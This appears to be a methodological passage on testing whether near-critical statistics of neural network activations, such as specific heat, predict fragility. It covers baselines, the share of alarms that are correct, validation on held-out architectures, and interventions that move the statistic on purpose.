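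A study should first define the "bad state" it is testing for, because the term can mean several things. For adversarial error, the study should name the attack, the largest change it may make to an image and the number of steps it may take. For distribution shift, it should name the new inputs and measure the loss of accuracy on them. For memorisation, it could count the training sequences that a language model completes word for word from a prompt of fixed length. A signature might track one of these outcomes and not the others, so measuring all three and reporting only the best result would exaggerate the signature's success.

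A diagnostic meant to flag individual inputs should be tested on how well it predicts the network's actual errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise the common practice of testing detectors on whether they recognise inputs from a different data set. Under that test, a detector gets credit for flagging an unusual image that the network classifies correctly and for passing an ordinary image that the network misclassifies.

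The statistic needs an equally precise definition. An adequate one might be the specific heat at T = 1 of random groups of 100 units from the last hidden layer, with each unit's threshold set at the 90th percentile of its values on a separate reference set. Four statistics, 12 layers, three thresholds and two ways of choosing units would allow 288 analyses. At the usual 5% significance level, about 14 of them would look significant by chance. An experimenter unsure which analysis to use can try them all on a pilot group of networks, then test only one on new networks.

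The study should also state in advance whether it expects near-critical statistics to be a good or a bad sign. They are a bad sign if layers with such statistics are fragile, but a good one in the theory of Cubero and colleagues, and a study that would count either result as a success cannot refute either theory.

### Scoring a set of inputs or a single input

Specific heat cannot score a single input because it is the normalised variance of −log P, which *Dynamical criticality in the collective activity of a population of retinal neurons* calls surprise. The spectral exponent α cannot score a single input either. Both can be used to compare two networks on the same inputs, or one network's recent inputs with a reference set.

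One could try adding a new input to a reference set and seeing how far the specific heat moves. If the set has M inputs and the fitted model stays the same, an input with energy E changes the variance of the energy by about

[(E − Ē)² − Var(E)] / M,

where Ē is the average energy of the set. The new input affects this result only through its energy, so it is simpler to use the energy itself as the score.

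This is a form of density-based anomaly detection, which fits a probability model to normal data and then flags new data that have low probability under the model. The only unusual feature is that the model describes binary states, which omit how strongly each unit responded.

Low probability alone is a poor guide, however. Suppose that 100 independent units are each active for 10% of normal inputs. Complete silence is the most probable single state and has an energy of zero, yet it occurs only about once in 38,000 inputs. Normal inputs have an average energy of 22, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If a broken camera sent blank images that silenced the whole layer, a detector that flagged only high energies would miss them, because they would have the lowest possible energy.

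Detectors based on full models of images have the same problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reviews evidence that such models can give unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones, even when the model has learned the familiar distribution perfectly. Fitting the maximum entropy model more accurately would therefore not solve the problem. One remedy in that literature is to compare the model's probability with the probability from a second, background model. For a network layer, the background could be a model of independent units with the same mean activities, so the comparison would leave only the part of the energy that comes from coordination between units.

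Another remedy is to flag energies that are rare among normal inputs, whether high or low. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) does this with several statistics at once, including the log probability. If energy is the only statistic, the score depends on how often each energy E occurs, and by Aitchison and colleagues' relation the log of that frequency is S(E) − E, up to a constant. When a layer follows Zipf's law exactly, S(E) = E, so every input within the curve's range gets the same score. The closer a layer is to Zipf's law, the less the scores differ within that range, which makes unusual inputs there harder to detect.

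A theorem by Morningstar and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for less extreme cases. If the model is exact, the chance that the average surprise of s independent normal inputs differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most

Var(log P) / (s·ε²).

The variance in this formula is the specific heat multiplied by the number of units. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, each active for 20% of inputs, an average correlation of 0.05 raises the specific heat from about 0.31 to 15. The standard deviation of surprise rises from 18 to 122, so an abnormal input has to shift the energy seven times as far to stand out as clearly. Averaging over about 50 inputs would restore the original precision, but the score would again describe a set of inputs rather than a single one.

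### Baselines that the signal has to beat

Output confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class, requires no extra computation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as a baseline. The paper warns that the probabilities are misleading if taken at face value, but they can still be used to detect errors if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields under many kinds of shift and found this baseline the best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate alternatives rarely detected errors better. It also cites a benchmark on medical images in which no single score was best everywhere, so beating confidence on one data set does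 not show that a diagnostic is better in general.

The other baselines, computed from the same activations as the proposed signal, are the length of the activation vector, the share of active units, the average correlation between units, and the distance from the training activations. The share of active units and the average correlation matter most for specific heat, because they set its growth rate in the weak-correlation formula of Nonnenmacher and colleagues.

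Distance from the training activations can miss unfamiliar inputs whose activations resemble those of familiar ones, and a near-critical statistic would have the same limitation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Energy cannot recover a difference that the activations do not contain. To estimate how much difference there is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Its accuracy on held-out images gives a rough upper limit for detectors fitted only to familiar images.

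*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, offers a suitable test for signals that score sets of inputs. It sets each method's threshold so that 5% of familiar batches raise an alarm, then counts how many shifted batches each method detects. One of its baselines compares the distribution of output probabilities in the new batch with that in a reference batch. A 5% false-alarm rate can be too high for continuous use, since a monitor that checked one batch an hour would average more than one false alarm a day.

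### How many alarms are correct

Suppose 1% of inputs cause a failure, and a detector catches 80% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 cause failures and the detector flags 80 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless inputs. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct.

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.8% while the detector still caught 80% of failures. A study should therefore report the share of correct alarms at the failure rate expected in use. Whether 14% is acceptable depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. That share may be fine if an alarm sends an X-ray to a second radiologist, but not if it makes a car brake.

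Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, report measured results for a monitor that uses the same binary states as the entropy curve. For each digit, they stored the on-off patterns of a layer of 40 ReLU units on correctly classified training images. The monitor raised an alarm if a new image's pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted digit by more than a chosen number of units. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

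| Units allowed to differ | Images flagged | Alarms that were correct | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Allowing two units to differ tripled the share of alarms that were correct, but the monitor then missed five out of six errors. This method needs no fitted model or temperature, so it is also a natural baseline for judging the energy of a state.

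### Testing on networks that the signal has not seen

To measure what the near-critical statistic adds, an experimenter can fit one predictor of the outcome using the baselines alone and another using the baselines plus the statistic, then compare their predictions on networks not used to fit either. Holding out networks at random makes the test too easy, because networks that differ only in random seed are almost copies of each other and can end up in both the fitting and test sets. The test set should contain whole architecture families that were excluded from fitting.

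*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested a rule that recommends detectors based on measurements of trained networks. It fitted the rule on one architecture (VGG-13) and applied it to another (ResNet-18). The performance gap between the recommended detectors and the best available ones was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. Some properties of a trained network can therefore be informative across architectures.

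Seeds are still useful for measuring random variation, but they do not count as independent evidence. Arputharaj and colleagues accounted for related models by resampling whole groups that shared a base architecture, representation size and training objective, instead of single models. Weak correlations are hard to detect, so a study needs about 85 independent networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

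Research on generalisation measures shows that correlations can easily mislead. These measures are meant to predict, without test data, how much worse a network will do on new examples than on its training examples. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and tested about 40 measures. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

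They also considered an artificial measure that uses only a network's depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.362 over all pairs, ranking 68% of them correctly. When they compared only networks that differed in one setting and averaged over the settings, the score fell to 0.11. Depth affects generalisation, so any measure that depends on depth can appear to predict it. This check is essential for a finite-time Lyapunov exponent because its definition includes depth. A public competition on predicting generalisation, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), also scored measures by changing one setting at a time.

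A measure that predicts generalisation well on average can still fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten random seeds for each setting. Each measure predicted the wrong direction of change every time for at least one pair. The study discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was smaller than random variation, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between network widths. A study can therefore train thousands of networks and still have few useful tests of a signal.

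Small changes in training can also alter a measure with little effect on performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the path norm, which measures the size of a network's weights along all paths from input to output. For a ResNet-50 trained on small sets of clothing images, the path norm was around 100,000 with one common training algorithm and around 0.1 with another at the same learning rate, but test error barely changed. They recommend checking every new measure against changes of learning rate and training algorithm, and seeing whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted its training data.

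A signal for fragility should be stable when performance is stable, but it should also change when performance changes. Stability alone is not enough, because one of the more stable measures in their study gave almost the same values for easy and difficult data sets.

### Moving the statistic on purpose

A correlation that survives these tests may still come from a shared cause. Researchers can test this by changing the statistic and checking whether fragility also changes.

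The easiest interventions leave the network's output the same, such as rotating a language model's residual stream or rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Zhang and Louis similarly use training schedules that inflate the weights without changing any prediction. If the statistic changes under one of these interventions, it depends partly on something that cannot affect fragility.

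Such a statistic could still be useful as a symptom. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose weights can be multiplied by any positive number without changing its decisions. The size of the weights may predict error among classifiers trained the same way, because training links the two. But the prediction fails once someone rescales the weights. A monitor based on a symptom is therefore reliable only while the training method stays the same.

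A stronger test changes what the network computes. One could use two training penalties to produce the copies suggested earlier, which differ in correlation but not in mean activity. The first would pull the average correlation between units towards 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10, and the second would keep every unit active for 20% of inputs. Since binary states have no useful gradient, both penalties would act on a smooth approximation of the threshold. The weak-correlation formula predicts that specific heat would grow by about 0.006, 0.015 and 0.031 per unit. The experimenter would choose penalty strengths that give equal accuracy in a pilot run, then attack all the networks in the same way. Discarding networks afterwards for missing the accuracy target could bias the comparison.

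If adversarial error changed steadily with the target, correlation would be a plausible cause of fragility. But that result would not give specific heat any special role, because correlation and specific heat would have moved together. Separating them requires layers with the same mean activity and average correlation but different specific heat. The flat model shows that such layers are possible:

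| Share of units active | Mean activity | Average correlation | Growth of specific heat per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% on half of inputs, 29% on the other half | 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 18% on 95% of inputs, 59% on the other 5% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Training networks towards these two patterns would change specific heat eightfold while leaving both of its main baselines unchanged. If the networks were equally fragile, average correlation would be the better signal, and it would also take much less computation.

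Penalties have side effects, so the comparison also needs networks with a Jacobian penalty that reduces their sensitivity by the same amount. If the result is null, the experimenter should confirm that the statistic reached its target before concluding that it has no effect. Jiang and colleagues, who tested the 40 generalisation measures, warn that a penalty can make training harder, and that ordinary training may already control the same quantity without one.

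### Misleading results and how to expose them

| Misleading result | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific heat grows with the number of units | Random subsampling of correlated units | Compare with an artificial population that has the same mean activities and correlations |
| The signal predicts accuracy across a large collection of models | Depth, model family or publication year | Compare networks that differ in one setting, and hold out whole families |
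| The signal changes when the inputs change | A harmless change in activity or in the mix of classes | Score it against actual errors, with mean activity as a baseline |
| AUROC is high but most alarms are false | Failures are rare | Report the share of correct alarms at the expected failure rate |
| Blank inputs look completely normal | The score flags only high energies | Flag unusually low energies too |
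| Two equally good networks have different values | Arbitrary coordinates or weight scales | Rotate or rescale a layer while keeping the output fixed |
| A penalty on the statistic improves robustness | The penalty also reduces sensitivity | Compare with a Jacobian penalty that reduces sensitivity equally |
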